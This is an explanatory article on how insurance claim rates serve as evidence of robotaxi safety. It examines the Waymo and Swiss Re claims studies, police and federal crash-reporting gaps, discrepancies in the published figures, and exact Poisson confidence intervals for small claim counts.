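# Insurance claims as evidence of AI safety: robotaxis, human drivers and other deployments

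## What does an insurance claim record about a crash?

An insurance claim is a demand for payment after a loss. Motor insurers count the claims they receive and the cars they insure, so they can work out how often a given kind of driver or car leads to a claim. In 2020 the American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. A driverless car that dents a parked van leads to the same sort of claim as a human driver who does so, so researchers can compare their claims per mile and treat the difference as evidence of how safely the software drives. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have published such comparisons, which found far fewer claims per mile against Waymo's cars than against human drivers.

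Deaths would be a more direct measure, but they are rare. American roads saw 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, according to the *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At the national rate, there would be between three and four deaths over that distance. Getting an answer sooner requires counting less serious, more common events, and insurers have many records of those.

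### Automated driving systems

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving technology into levels. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car, such as one using Ford's BlueCruise, handles both at once, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in some circumstances, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no such person while it stays within its limits, so everyone inside is a passenger. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.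 Federal rules use "ADS" more loosely, for Levels 3 to 5 and for prototypes with a safety operator on board.

Comparing an ADS with a human benchmark requires counts of crashes and miles for both. ADS mileage is available only when a company volunteers it. Waymo does, but IIHS reports that other companies do not. Crash counts are even harder to compare, because ADS companies must report minor scrapes that human drivers often would not mention to anyone.

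### From impact to closed claim

In a hypothetical collision, Ben glances at his phone and rolls into the back of Ana's car, which is waiting at a red light. Ana has a stiff neck and her car needs a new bumper, but nobody calls the police.

Ana can demand the money from Ben's insurer. This is a third-party liability claim because Ana has no contract with that insurer and says that its customer was responsible for her loss. The collision produces two such claims. The damage to her bumper falls under Ben's property-damage liability cover, which pays for harm to other people's vehicles and property, and her neck injury falls under his bodily-injury liability cover.

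She could also make a first-party claim, which is a claim on her own insurance. Collision cover pays to repair her car whoever was to blame, minus a deductible, the first part of the loss, which she pays herself. Medical payments cover pays her doctor's bills up to a limit. Her insurer may then try to recover its money from Ben's insurer. Ben's own collision cover, if he bought any, pays for the damage to the front of his car. In states with no-fault rules, injured people claim from their own insurer first, so fewer injuries there lead to claims on the other driver's liability cover. The Waymo and Swiss Re studies count only third-party claims.

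Ben's insurer hands the file to an adjuster, who investigates and settles the claim. In *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, a paper for a US association of mutual insurers, Odom (2025) writes that adjusters collect driver and witness statements, accident reports and photographs of the scene. Odom thinks they must now ask for data from the vehicles too. The adjuster decides whether Ben's policy covers the event, how much of the blame is his, and what the damage is worth. A car hit from behind at a red light is an easy case. When two drivers each say that the other drifted out of lane, the adjuster may split the blame between them or refuse to pay.

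Early on, the adjuster also enters a case reserve, an estimate of what the insurer has still to pay on that claim, say $2,500 for the bumper and $8,000 for Ana's neck injury. The repair bill comes in at $2,700, the insurer pays it within the month, and the property-damage claim closes with payment. Ana needs physiotherapy and hires a lawyer, so the adjuster raises the injury reserve to $20,000, and a year and a half later the two sides settle for $14,000. Until then, the recorded cost of the injury was only the adjuster's estimate. Actuaries call these changes in counts and costs, as late claims arrive and open ones close, claim development. A study that stops counting a few months after the last crash will include most of the property-damage claims but a smaller share of the injury claims.

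Claims can also close without payment. Ana might lose interest, the adjuster might find that Ben was not at fault or that his policy had lapsed, or the legal deadline for suing might pass. An insurer that opens a file for every phone call will record more claims than one that waits until it expects to pay, so a comparison of two groups has to treat unpaid claims the same way in both.

The insurer's database keeps only a few details of each claim: the date and place, the type of cover, whether the claim is open or closed, the amount paid and the reserve. The adjuster's notes describe what happened in the crash, but comparisons of claim rates don't use them.

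### Frequency, severity and exposure

Raw counts of claims mean little without exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced a claim. Insurers usually measure it in vehicle-years (one car insured for one year), since they know how many cars they cover and seldom know how far each one went. Studies of driverless cars use miles. Three quantities follow:

- Claim frequency = number of claims ÷ exposure
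- Claim severity = total cost of claims ÷ number of claims
- Expected cost per unit of exposure = frequency × severity

Suppose that a group of human drivers covers 200 million miles and has 600 property-damage claims, which cost $3 million in total. Frequency is 3 claims per million miles, severity is $5,000 per claim, and the expected cost is $15,000 per million miles. A robotaxi fleet covers 20 million miles and has 30 claims at $10,000 each. Its frequency is half the human figure, at 1.5 claims per million miles, but its severity is double, so the expected cost is the same. Whether the fleet is "safer" depends on which of these three measures is used. A fleet that avoided minor collisions but still had the serious ones would produce similar figures.

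The unit of exposure can also reverse a result. If each robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year and each private car 12,000, the same frequencies come to 0.09 claims per vehicle-year for the robotaxi and 0.036 for the private car. Measured per vehicle, the robotaxis look two and a half times worse, even though they have half as many claims per mile.

Insurers were drawing conclusions from claim rates long before self-driving cars. Odom describes underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price) as based on driver behaviour, accident history and traffic offences, with actuarial studies linking past conduct to future accidents. Many insurers set a single rate for a whole commercial fleet. Claims were also used to judge equipment, by comparing cars that have a feature with cars that lack it. Odom cites figures from IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, in which automatic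 emergency braking was associated with 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes but only 14% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. These figures are compatible because a liability claim can result from any type of crash, including the many that better braking would not prevent, so a claim rate dilutes the effect of a feature that works on one type.

### Police reports, and the crashes missing from them

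Most of what researchers know about human crashes comes from the police, who recorded an estimated 6.1 million of them in the United States in 2023. A crash enters these records only if someone tells the police and an officer writes a report. For crashes without injury, that often depends on whether the damage reaches a dollar threshold. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists the thresholds by state. Among the states where Waymo operates, the threshold is $300 in Arizona, $500 in Georgia, and $1,000 in California and Texas. In Hawaii and Vermont it is $3,000. IIHS notes that many drivers don't report crashes even above the threshold, some of them to protect their insurance premiums.

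In a report published by NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes in 2019 never entered police records. Across all crashes, the share is 53.2%, or about 7.5 million of 14.2 million. Police records are more complete for worse injuries. They omit about a third of people with minor injuries and 6.3% of those with serious ones, but include everyone who died.

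These rates come from an older survey, conducted in 2009 and 2010, in which interviewers spoke to roughly 2,300 households where the respondent had been in a crash during the previous year. Respondents had reported 78.8% of the damage-only crashes to an insurer and 64.2% to the police. They had reported 20.4% only to an insurer, 5.8% only to the police and 15.3% to neither. Insurance records showed significantly more claims from such crashes than the survey implied, and in an earlier edition of the report the analysts judged those records more accurate. That choice helps explain why the final estimate of unreported damage-only crashes is so far above the survey's 35.8%. The standard figure for what police data leave out therefore already relies on insurance claims.

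Waymo's safety page cites the same report for the share of damage-only crashes missing from police records, but gives it as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The report has 59.7%, so the second figure is miscopied. To correct a police count for the missing crashes, an analyst divides it by the share that the police did record. With 59.7% missing, this multiplies the human crash rate by about 2.5, while with 69.7% it would multiply it by 3.3. The error does not affect Waymo's own injury comparison, which uses the correct figure of 32% for injury crashes, a factor of about 1.5.

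Police reports are also imprecise about who was hurt and how badly. Officers judge injuries at the scene, mostly without medical training. In older federal data on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 26% of the people police marked as uninjured were injured, and 32% of those marked as incapacitated had only a minor injury.

### The Standing General Order

Automated vehicle crashes also have a separate federal record. NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO), issued in 2021, requires named companies to report their crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies if the ADS was running at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the end of it. The company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, set off an airbag or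 left a vehicle needing a tow. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The company must still report crashes below that amount if its vehicle was the only one involved or was the striking vehicle. The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, verified or not. Sources include lawsuits and insurance claims, so a claim can itself trigger an SGO report.

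Before the amendment, companies had to report every ADS crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, so counts from before and after June 2025 do not form one series. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle bumped a stationary ADS car. The new wording seems to leave a small gap. It does not require a report when another car strikes the ADS car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but does not go to hospital. Waymo's page still states that companies must report every alleged injury, which fits the earlier versions better than this one.

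Many SGO entries describe very slight contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. IIHS reviewed 736 crashes that occurred on public roads between 2021 and 2024 while the automation was running, and judged only 22% serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Comparing an ADS's rate of SGO crashes per mile with a human rate based on police reports would therefore make the ADS look much worse than it is.

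The larger omission is exposure, meaning how many vehicles a company runs and how far they travel. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that companies need not disclose either figure and that some crashes may appear twice. Commenters pressed for changes in 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

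### What brings a crash into the claims record

A third-party insurance claim begins when someone seeks money from another party's insurer, whether or not the police attended the crash or it met a federal reporting threshold. Claims therefore include many small collisions that the police never hear about, and insurers can match claims to a known number of insured cars. But these claims miss dents that drivers settle in cash and crashes that damage only the driver's own car, such as hitting a tree, because there is no third party to pay. Large fleets sometimes cover the first layer of loss themselves, and their contracts then determine whether a small claim reaches the insurer's files. Those files are private, so outsiders see only what insurers choose to publish.

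A crash in Atlanta in September 2026 shows how much the records can differ. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the text that Waymo sent to NHTSA. A Waymo car was stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane when a passenger car hit it from behind, and a passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury. This counts as a Waymo crash with an injury in the SGO data, but it appears in police data only if an officer wrote a report. The passenger would most naturally claim against the insurer of the car behind, and if they claim only there, Waymo's liability record will contain nothing. If the passenger also claims against Waymo, an adjuster will open a file and may well close it without paying.

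## What did the Waymo and Swiss Re claims studies find?

Waymo and Swiss Re have twice published totals from their private claims files. Their 2023 study covered 3.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, over which Waymo's cars had three property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims. Their 2024 study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims. At the claim rates of human drivers living in the same areas, there would have been about 78 property-damage claims and 26 bodily-injury claims over those 25.3 million miles.

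The 25.3 million miles studied are about 9% of what Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026. Waymo and Swiss Re do not appear to have published a third claims study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, discusses both earlier studies in its review of the evidence.

Swiss Re supplied the claims data for human drivers, and Waymo supplied the data for its own vehicles. Three Swiss Re employees and three Waymo employees wrote the 2023 paper, although Waymo announced it as research "led by Swiss Re". The companies had been partners since 2022. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because neither company has released its individual claims.

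### The 2023 study

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's driving from January 2018 to the start of August 2023. A Waymo employee drove some of those miles with the automation off. The automated driving system drove most of them with a trained employee behind the wheel, ready to take over. The remaining 3,868,506 miles were driverless.

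When an employee supervising the car grabs the wheel just before impact, it can be unclear whether to count the crash against the employee or the automated driving system (ADS). The researchers counted it as an ADS crash if the system had been on at any time in the last five seconds before impact, or if a manoeuvre by the ADS had put the car in the situation that led to the crash. These rules prevent crashes that the ADS led to from being blamed on the employee because of a last-moment takeover.

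The human benchmark came from Swiss Re's records for 2016 to 2021, which covered more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles. The researchers calculated a separate benchmark for each kind of Waymo driving, because each kind was divided differently between Phoenix and San Francisco. For both Waymo and human drivers, they counted claims that an insurer had paid or would probably pay, and treated payment as a sign that the insurer's customer was at least partly responsible.

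The paper reports rates. Multiplying them by the miles gives the claim counts in this table.

| Who was driving | Miles | Property-damage claims (expected at human rate) | Rate per million miles (human benchmark) | Bodily-injury claims (expected at human rate) | Rate per million miles (human benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, automation off | 14.4 million | 32 (48) | 2.22 (3.34) | 8 (15) | 0.55 (1.01) |
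| ADS, employee supervising | 35.2 million | 6 (112) | 0.17 (3.17) | 3 (38) | 0.09 (1.09) |
| ADS alone | 3.9 million | 3 (13) | 0.78 (3.26) | 0 (4) | 0.00 (1.11) |

For the driverless miles, the property-damage rate was 76% below the benchmark. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count) was 0.16 to 2.27 claims per million miles. For injuries, the interval was zero to 0.95, with the upper end only a little below the human rate of 1.11. Waymo wrote that its technology had "completely eliminated" bodily-injury claims. There had been none so far, but human drivers would have had only about four over the same distance.

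Di Lillo and colleagues also pooled the supervised and driverless miles and found reductions of 93% for both types of claim. The pooled figure covers far more driving, 39.1 million miles, but a trained employee was supervising for nine-tenths of it, so it measures how well the software and the employee perform together. Without the employee, the property-damage rate was more than four times as high, at 0.78 claims per million miles compared with 0.17. Chance could explain much of that difference, because the driverless fleet had only three claims and the supervised fleet six. The two fleets also divided their miles differently between the cities.

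Waymo's employees, driving with the automation off, had 34% fewer property-damage claims than local residents, so something other than the software lowered the rate. The employees were trained and worked under strict safety guidelines, and they may also have driven at easier times or on easier roads. They are arguably a fairer comparison for the driverless cars than the general public is. The driverless cars' property-damage rate was not significantly lower than the employees' by the paper's own test, which requires that the two intervals not overlap. The interval was 0.16 to 2.27 for the driverless cars and 1.52 to 3.13 for the employees.

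The 2024 study largely settles that point for property damage. Its driverless rate was 0.36 claims per million miles, and the upper end of the interval, 0.68, is less than half the lower end of the employees' interval. The two intervals for injuries still overlap slightly.

Timing is another weakness of the 2023 result. The researchers counted Waymo's claims on August 1, 2023, the day the driving period ended. Waymo (2023) had announced its first million driverless miles only that February, so roughly three-quarters of the driverless miles were at most about seven months old. The human drivers' claims were from 2021 or earlier and had had much longer to come in. Di Lillo and colleagues acknowledged that more claims could still come in, but thought late ones less likely for Waymo because it detects collisions promptly. Prompt detection helps an insurer open a file early, but it does not make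 an injured person decide any sooner whether to claim, so the count of zero injury claims was provisional.

A revised version, *Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers*, appeared in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024, and later work such as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites this version. The revised version's abstract emphasizes the method more than the result, and recommends that regulators use the method to judge other companies' vehicles.

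### How the 2024 study built its human benchmark

The larger study, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues' *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), used the same basic design. Swiss Re started with more than 500,000 claims involving human drivers and more than 200 billion miles of their driving, from 2017 to 2022. The researchers used those records to estimate how many claims local human drivers would have generated over Waymo's 25.3 million miles.

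The researchers first selected cars by garaging ZIP code, the postal area where the owner keeps the car. An insurer knows this for every car it covers, including those that never crash. According to the 2023 paper, the insurer's data did not show where crashes happened, so a driver who lives in central Phoenix and crashes 60 miles away still counts towards central Phoenix. Di Lillo and colleagues defended this method because insurers set local prices in the same way, since most claims arise close to home. They expected the mismatch to make no material difference, but did not measure it.

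The next step was to convert vehicle-years into miles. Suppose the selected cars account for 100,000 vehicle-years and have 3,700 property-damage claims. If each car covers 12,000 miles a year, the group has driven 1.2 billion miles, and its rate is 3.08 claims per million miles. If each car covers 10,000 miles a year, the same claims give a rate of 3.70. The benchmark therefore depends on an estimate of how far people drive, and a lower estimate makes human drivers look worse.

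For the 2023 study, Di Lillo and colleagues used federal traffic counts and vehicle registrations to estimate human drivers' mileage in each city and year, once for the whole state and once for the urban area. The state figure was higher and so gave a lower human claim rate. The researchers chose it because it made the test harder for Waymo. The confidence intervals around the human rates don't allow for error in this mileage estimate. They are very narrow (3.24 to 3.27 for property damage in the 2023 driverless comparison) because they reflect only the large number of claims.

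The researchers then combined the cities in proportion to Waymo's driving:

Human benchmark = sum over cities of (share of Waymo's miles in the city × human claim rate in the city)

If Waymo drove 60% of its miles in a city with 2.5 human claims per million miles and 40% in a city with 4, the benchmark would be 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.1. A plain average of the two cities would give 3.25, which would be right only for a fleet that split its miles evenly. Without weighting by miles, Waymo could look safer simply by driving more in the city with the lower claim rate.

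The 2024 study excluded non-contact claims, in which nothing touched the insured vehicle. For example, a cyclist might swerve away from a car, fall and blame its driver. Excluding these claims makes the count closer to a count of collisions, but it gives up one of the advantages of insurance data that the 2023 paper had listed, which is that claims can include injuries that police reports miss because there was no collision.

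Of the remaining claims, the study counted those that had closed with a payment and open claims that were likely to end in one. Including open claims allowed the study to cover recent driving, but it means that some of the count depends on claims handlers' forecasts.

The 2023 paper counted only liability claims, so it would not include an injury if medical payments coverage paid the whole cost and the injured person never made a claim against anyone.

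One collision can lead to both types of claim, so the nine property-damage claims and two injury claims may have come from fewer than eleven crashes. The 2023 paper did not grade injuries by severity because the insurers' data recorded what each claim cost but not how badly the person was hurt. Its injury claim rate therefore counts a stiff neck the same as a broken spine.

### Results over 25.3 million miles

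Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), the company's announcement, gives the main counts:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from all human drivers | Expected from human drivers of recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 63 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 21 |

Waymo had 0.36 property-damage claims per million miles, 88% lower than the 3.08 for all human drivers. Its bodily-injury rate was 0.08, 92% lower than their 1.04. Applying the 2023 study's interval method to these counts gives a range of 0.16 to 0.68 for Waymo's property-damage rate and 0.01 to 0.29 for its injury rate. This means that Waymo's nine property-damage claims are compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over that distance, and its two injury claims with an average of well under one to about 7. Even the upper ends of these ranges are far below the number of claims either group of human drivers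 would have produced.

At the 2024 study's rate of 0.08 injury claims per million miles, a fleet that drove 3.9 million miles would have no injury claims about three times in four. Zero injury claims, the 2023 study's result, was therefore the most likely outcome even for a fleet that does sometimes injure people. The 2024 study's 25.3 million miles probably include the earlier 3.9 million, so its result shouldn't be treated as an independent repeat of the 2023 one.

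Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, and were counted because they might well end in payment. If one later closed without payment, the reduction would rise from 92% to 96%. One more claim, perhaps filed late by a passenger, would lower it to 88%. The exact percentage therefore means little, but no plausible outcome for these two claims would bring Waymo's total near the 26 expected from human drivers.

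### The latest-generation benchmark

The 2024 study added a second human benchmark, restricted to cars from model year 2018 on, because some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers overall might come from the vehicles. Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the benchmark for all human drivers includes fifteen-year-old cars with no modern safety equipment. Many of the cars in the second benchmark can brake automatically, warn of a collision ahead, monitor the blind spot or help the driver stay in lane.

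Drivers of these newer cars had about 19% fewer claims per mile than human drivers as a whole, for both property damage and injury. Compared with the newer-car drivers, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These reductions are only two percentage points smaller than those against all human drivers, because Waymo had so few claims that lowering the expected number by about a fifth makes little difference.

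The benchmark captures the combined effect of recent cars and the people who buy them, so the safety equipment may not account for all of the 19%. An effect of that size from the equipment is plausible, given the 14% reduction in such claims that Odom cites for automatic emergency braking. But people who own recent cars tend to have higher incomes, and fewer of them are teenagers. They may also commute at different times or drive further in a year. Separating the two effects would take a comparison of similar drivers with and without the equipment.

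The newer cars' claims may also come from different years. A 2021 model could hardly have had a claim in 2018, so the newer cars' records skew toward the later part of the 2017 to 2022 period, which includes the pandemic. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, the comparison may partly reflect differences in traffic.

Subject to its other limits, the study directly shows whether Waymo taxis draw fewer claims than recent cars with their current drivers. It doesn't directly show how much better the software is than a typical driver given a new car, because that driver might do worse in the car than its present owners do.

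Model year is also a rough guide to equipment. Some 2018 cars came without automatic braking, and the benchmark averages them with the best-equipped ones. Waymo headed its announcement with the statement that it is "safer than even the most advanced human-driven vehicles", but the study compared it with recent cars as a group rather than with the most advanced ones.

### Discrepancies in the papers

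The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the model years in its latest-generation benchmark, giving 2018 to 2021 in one place and 2018 to 2022 in another. Waymo used 2018 to 2021 in its announcement. The 2023 paper does not help resolve the discrepancy because it had no benchmark of this kind. The effect is probably small, because 2022 models could have been on the road for only a short part of the claims period.

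The 2024 paper also puts 73.3% of the 2023 study's driverless miles in San Francisco and 26.7% in Phoenix. The 2023 paper does not give the split, but other mileage figures suggest that someone swapped the two numbers. At 26.7%, Waymo would have driven just over 1 million driverless miles in Phoenix by August 2023. But it had already reached a million in total by February, and nearly all of those must have been in Phoenix, because IIHS reports only 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco for all of 2022. The published split would therefore mean that Waymo almost stopped driving in Phoenix for the next half-year, though it went on to drive 20.9 million miles there in 2024.

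Swapping the numbers gives Phoenix about 2.8 million miles and San Francisco about 1 million, which fits much better. If the mistake is only in the later paper's text, it changes no result. If it also affected the weights in the 2023 calculation, the human benchmark for driverless miles would be somewhat wrong. This would probably not have changed the conclusion, because the property-damage rate varied only from 3.17 to 3.34 across the benchmarks in the 2023 paper.

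Di Lillo and colleagues attribute the differences between the 2023 benchmarks to the mix of Phoenix and San Francisco miles, but something else must also have differed, perhaps the set of ZIP codes or the weight given to each year. With each city's human claim rates fixed, changing the mix should move the property-damage and injury rates either always in the same direction or always in opposite directions. But both rates rise from the supervised benchmark to the driverless one. From the driverless benchmark to the manual one, the property-damage rate rises and the injury rate falls, by far more than rounding could explain.

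The human data raise a similar question, because the totals in the 2024 study imply a lower claim rate than its benchmarks do. 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles is about 2.5 claims per million miles, but the benchmark rates of 3.08 for property damage and 1.04 for bodily injury add up to 4.12. The 2023 study's figures were much closer, at 4.8 from the totals and 4.37 from the benchmarks. Weighting by city could account for part of the gap, and the 200 billion miles may include drivers from outside the benchmark's ZIP codes. Publishing the human claims and miles for each city would clear this up and show how many claims each city's benchmark is based on.

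## How much can so few claims prove?

Waymo's result over 25.3 million miles depends on eleven claims, nine for property damage and two for bodily injury. If the same cars drove the same distance again on the same roads, the counts would probably differ slightly by chance. The larger those chance differences are likely to be, the less the result can prove.

### Why analysts use the Poisson distribution

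In any one mile, a robotaxi has a tiny chance of causing a claim, and it drives millions of miles. If a claim in one mile makes a claim in the next no more or less likely, the total follows the Poisson distribution. When the long-run average for a given distance is μ claims, the chance of getting exactly k claims is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

A late-night mile in San Francisco may be more dangerous than a morning mile in Phoenix, but the total number of claims can still follow a Poisson distribution, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson.

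A Poisson count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. A fleet that averages 100 claims will usually be within about 10 of that number, or 10%. A fleet that averages four will often be off by two, or 50%.

Human drivers would have had about 26 bodily-injury claims over the 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had two. If Waymo's true average were also 26, the chance of two claims or fewer would be e^(−26) × (1 + 26 + 338), or about one in 500 million. If it were 21, the number expected from drivers of recent models, the chance would be about one in five million. Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for the gap, but two claims are too few to measure its size precisely.

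More data on human drivers would barely reduce the uncertainty in this comparison. On its safety page, Waymo held its own record fixed at 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million driverless miles and varied the human mileage behind the benchmark. Beyond 100 million human miles, adding more made almost no difference to the confidence interval. Swiss Re's 200 billion miles are far more than the comparison needs, and nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's eleven claims.

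### The exact interval

The usual shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root. For two claims, this gives −0.8 to 4.8. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too low, because the shortcut assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but the Poisson distribution is lopsided when counts are small.

The exact interval, also called the Garwood interval, uses the Poisson formula directly. Its upper limit is the average at which a count as low as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is the average at which a count as high as the observed one would have only a 2.5% chance. For k claims, the limits are:

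- Lower limit = ½ × χ²(0.025; 2k)
- Upper limit = ½ × χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ²(p; d) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls with probability p, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. For two claims, the limits are 0.242 and 7.225. The upper limit can be checked by hand, because the probability of two or fewer claims when 7.225 are expected is e^(−7.225) × (1 + 7.225 + 26.1) = 0.025. Dividing both limits by 25.3 million miles gives a rate of 0.010 to 0.286 claims per million miles.

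| Type of claim | Waymo's count | 95% limits on the average count | 95% limits per million miles | Smallest reduction against all drivers | Smallest reduction against drivers of recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 4.12 to 17.08 | 0.163 to 0.675 | 78% | 73% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.010 to 0.286 | 73% | 66% |

The last two columns compare Waymo's upper limit with the human benchmark. For injury claims, measured against all drivers, this gives a reduction of 1 − 0.286 ÷ 1.04, or about 73%. The best estimate is still 92%, but 73% is more cautious because it allows for the possibility that Waymo's low claim count may be partly luck.

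The best estimates also put Waymo's reduction in injury claims (92%) slightly above its reduction in property-damage claims (88%), but two injury claims are too few to show that the difference is real.

These limits allow only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark.

### Open and late claims

If both open injury claims closed without payment, the count would be zero and the upper limit would be 3.69 claims, or 0.146 per million miles. The smallest reduction consistent with the data, compared with all drivers, would rise from 73% to 86%. Even a count of zero would not show a 100% reduction, because a fleet that averaged three injury claims over this distance would still have none about one time in twenty.

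Waymo would have needed about 15 more injury claims before its interval reached the number expected from all human drivers. With 16 claims in total, the upper limit would be just under that number, and with 17 it would be above it. Against drivers of recent models, the interval would reach the benchmark at about 12 injury claims in total, where the upper limit is almost exactly 21. For property damage, it would reach the benchmark for all drivers at about 61 claims, compared with the nine Waymo had.

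An increase would most likely come from late claims, mainly for injuries, because someone with a sore back may wait months to see whether it heals before calling a lawyer. In Arizona, California and Texas, injured people generally have two years to sue.

As in the first study, people had had less time to make claims against Waymo than against human drivers. If Waymo's 25.3 million miles include the 3.9 million from the earlier study, it drove about 85% of them after August 1, 2023. The second study came out in 2024, so anyone hurt during those miles had had less than 17 months to make a claim. Counting open claims helps with slow settlements but misses claims that nobody has made yet.

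If only half of the eventual injury claims had reached the insurer, the best estimate would double to four and the upper limit to 14.4, so the smallest reduction would fall to 45%. Nearly three-quarters of the eventual claims would have to be missing for the upper limit to reach the benchmark for all drivers, and about two-thirds for it to reach the benchmark based on recent models. This test is harsher than counting up to 17 because it increases the uncertainty along with the count. Even so, a delay long enough to leave that many claims missing would be surprising for ordinary motor insurance. Waymo and Swiss Re could resolve the question by publishing an updated count for the same miles.

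### When one crash leads to several claims

The Poisson formula assumes that claims arrive independently, but one crash can produce several claims. If a robotaxi runs into a car carrying three people, the crash could lead to three injury claims within a week. The formula would treat them as three independent events.

Such grouping makes the exact interval too narrow. If every injury crash led to two claims, Waymo's two claims would come from one crash. The exact interval for one crash is 0.025 to 5.57 crashes, or 0.05 to 11.1 claims. The smallest reduction against all drivers would then be 58%, down from 73%. If the nine property-damage claims came from three crashes with three claims each, the smallest reduction for property damage would be 66%.

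Neither adjustment brings Waymo close to the human rate, and real crashes are probably less tightly grouped than the adjustments assume. An analyst could avoid the problem by counting crashes that led to at least one claim. A software fault that affected many cars at once would violate the assumption more seriously, and no adjustment based on a period without such a fault could account for it.

### Why overlapping intervals can hide a difference

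The no-overlap test that Di Lillo and colleagues used in 2023 is stricter than an ordinary test at the 5% level. Suppose two rates have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s either way, so the rates must differ by 3.92s before the intervals separate. But the standard error of the difference is about 1.41s, because the two errors are unlikely to be large in opposite directions at once. The ordinary test therefore needs a difference of only 2.77s. The no-overlap test has a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

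The rule makes little difference in comparisons with the human benchmark because the human interval is narrow. It matters more when both counts are small, as in the injury comparison with Waymo's employees, where the intervals overlap slightly.

A direct test of the two claim rates gives a clearer answer. The employees had eight injury claims over 14.4 million miles, and the driverless cars had two over 25.3 million. The driverless cars covered 64% of the combined miles, so if the true rates were equal, they should have had about six of the ten claims. The chance of two or fewer would be about 0.6%. Doubling that to allow for a difference in either direction gives 1.2%, which is significant at the usual 5% level. The driverless cars thus probably had a lower true rate of injury claims per mile than the trained employees, although the two groups drove in different years and partly in different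 cities, and the later study left out claims without contact.

In the 2023 property-damage comparison, the driverless cars had three claims and the employees 32. The same test gives a two-sided probability of about 9%, so chance remains a reasonable explanation for the difference.

### Deaths

At the national death rate for 2023, 25.3 million miles would produce about 0.3 deaths. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have a 73% chance of no deaths over that distance, and a fleet twice as deadly would still have a more than 50% chance. The claims studies therefore provide almost no direct evidence about deaths, however low the claim frequency is.

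Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how many miles a fleet would need. They started with the simplest case, in which nobody dies. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. A fleet that does so can claim a death rate no higher than 1 − R with confidence C, where:

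C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, and how far to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it were 20% safer than human drivers.

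| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

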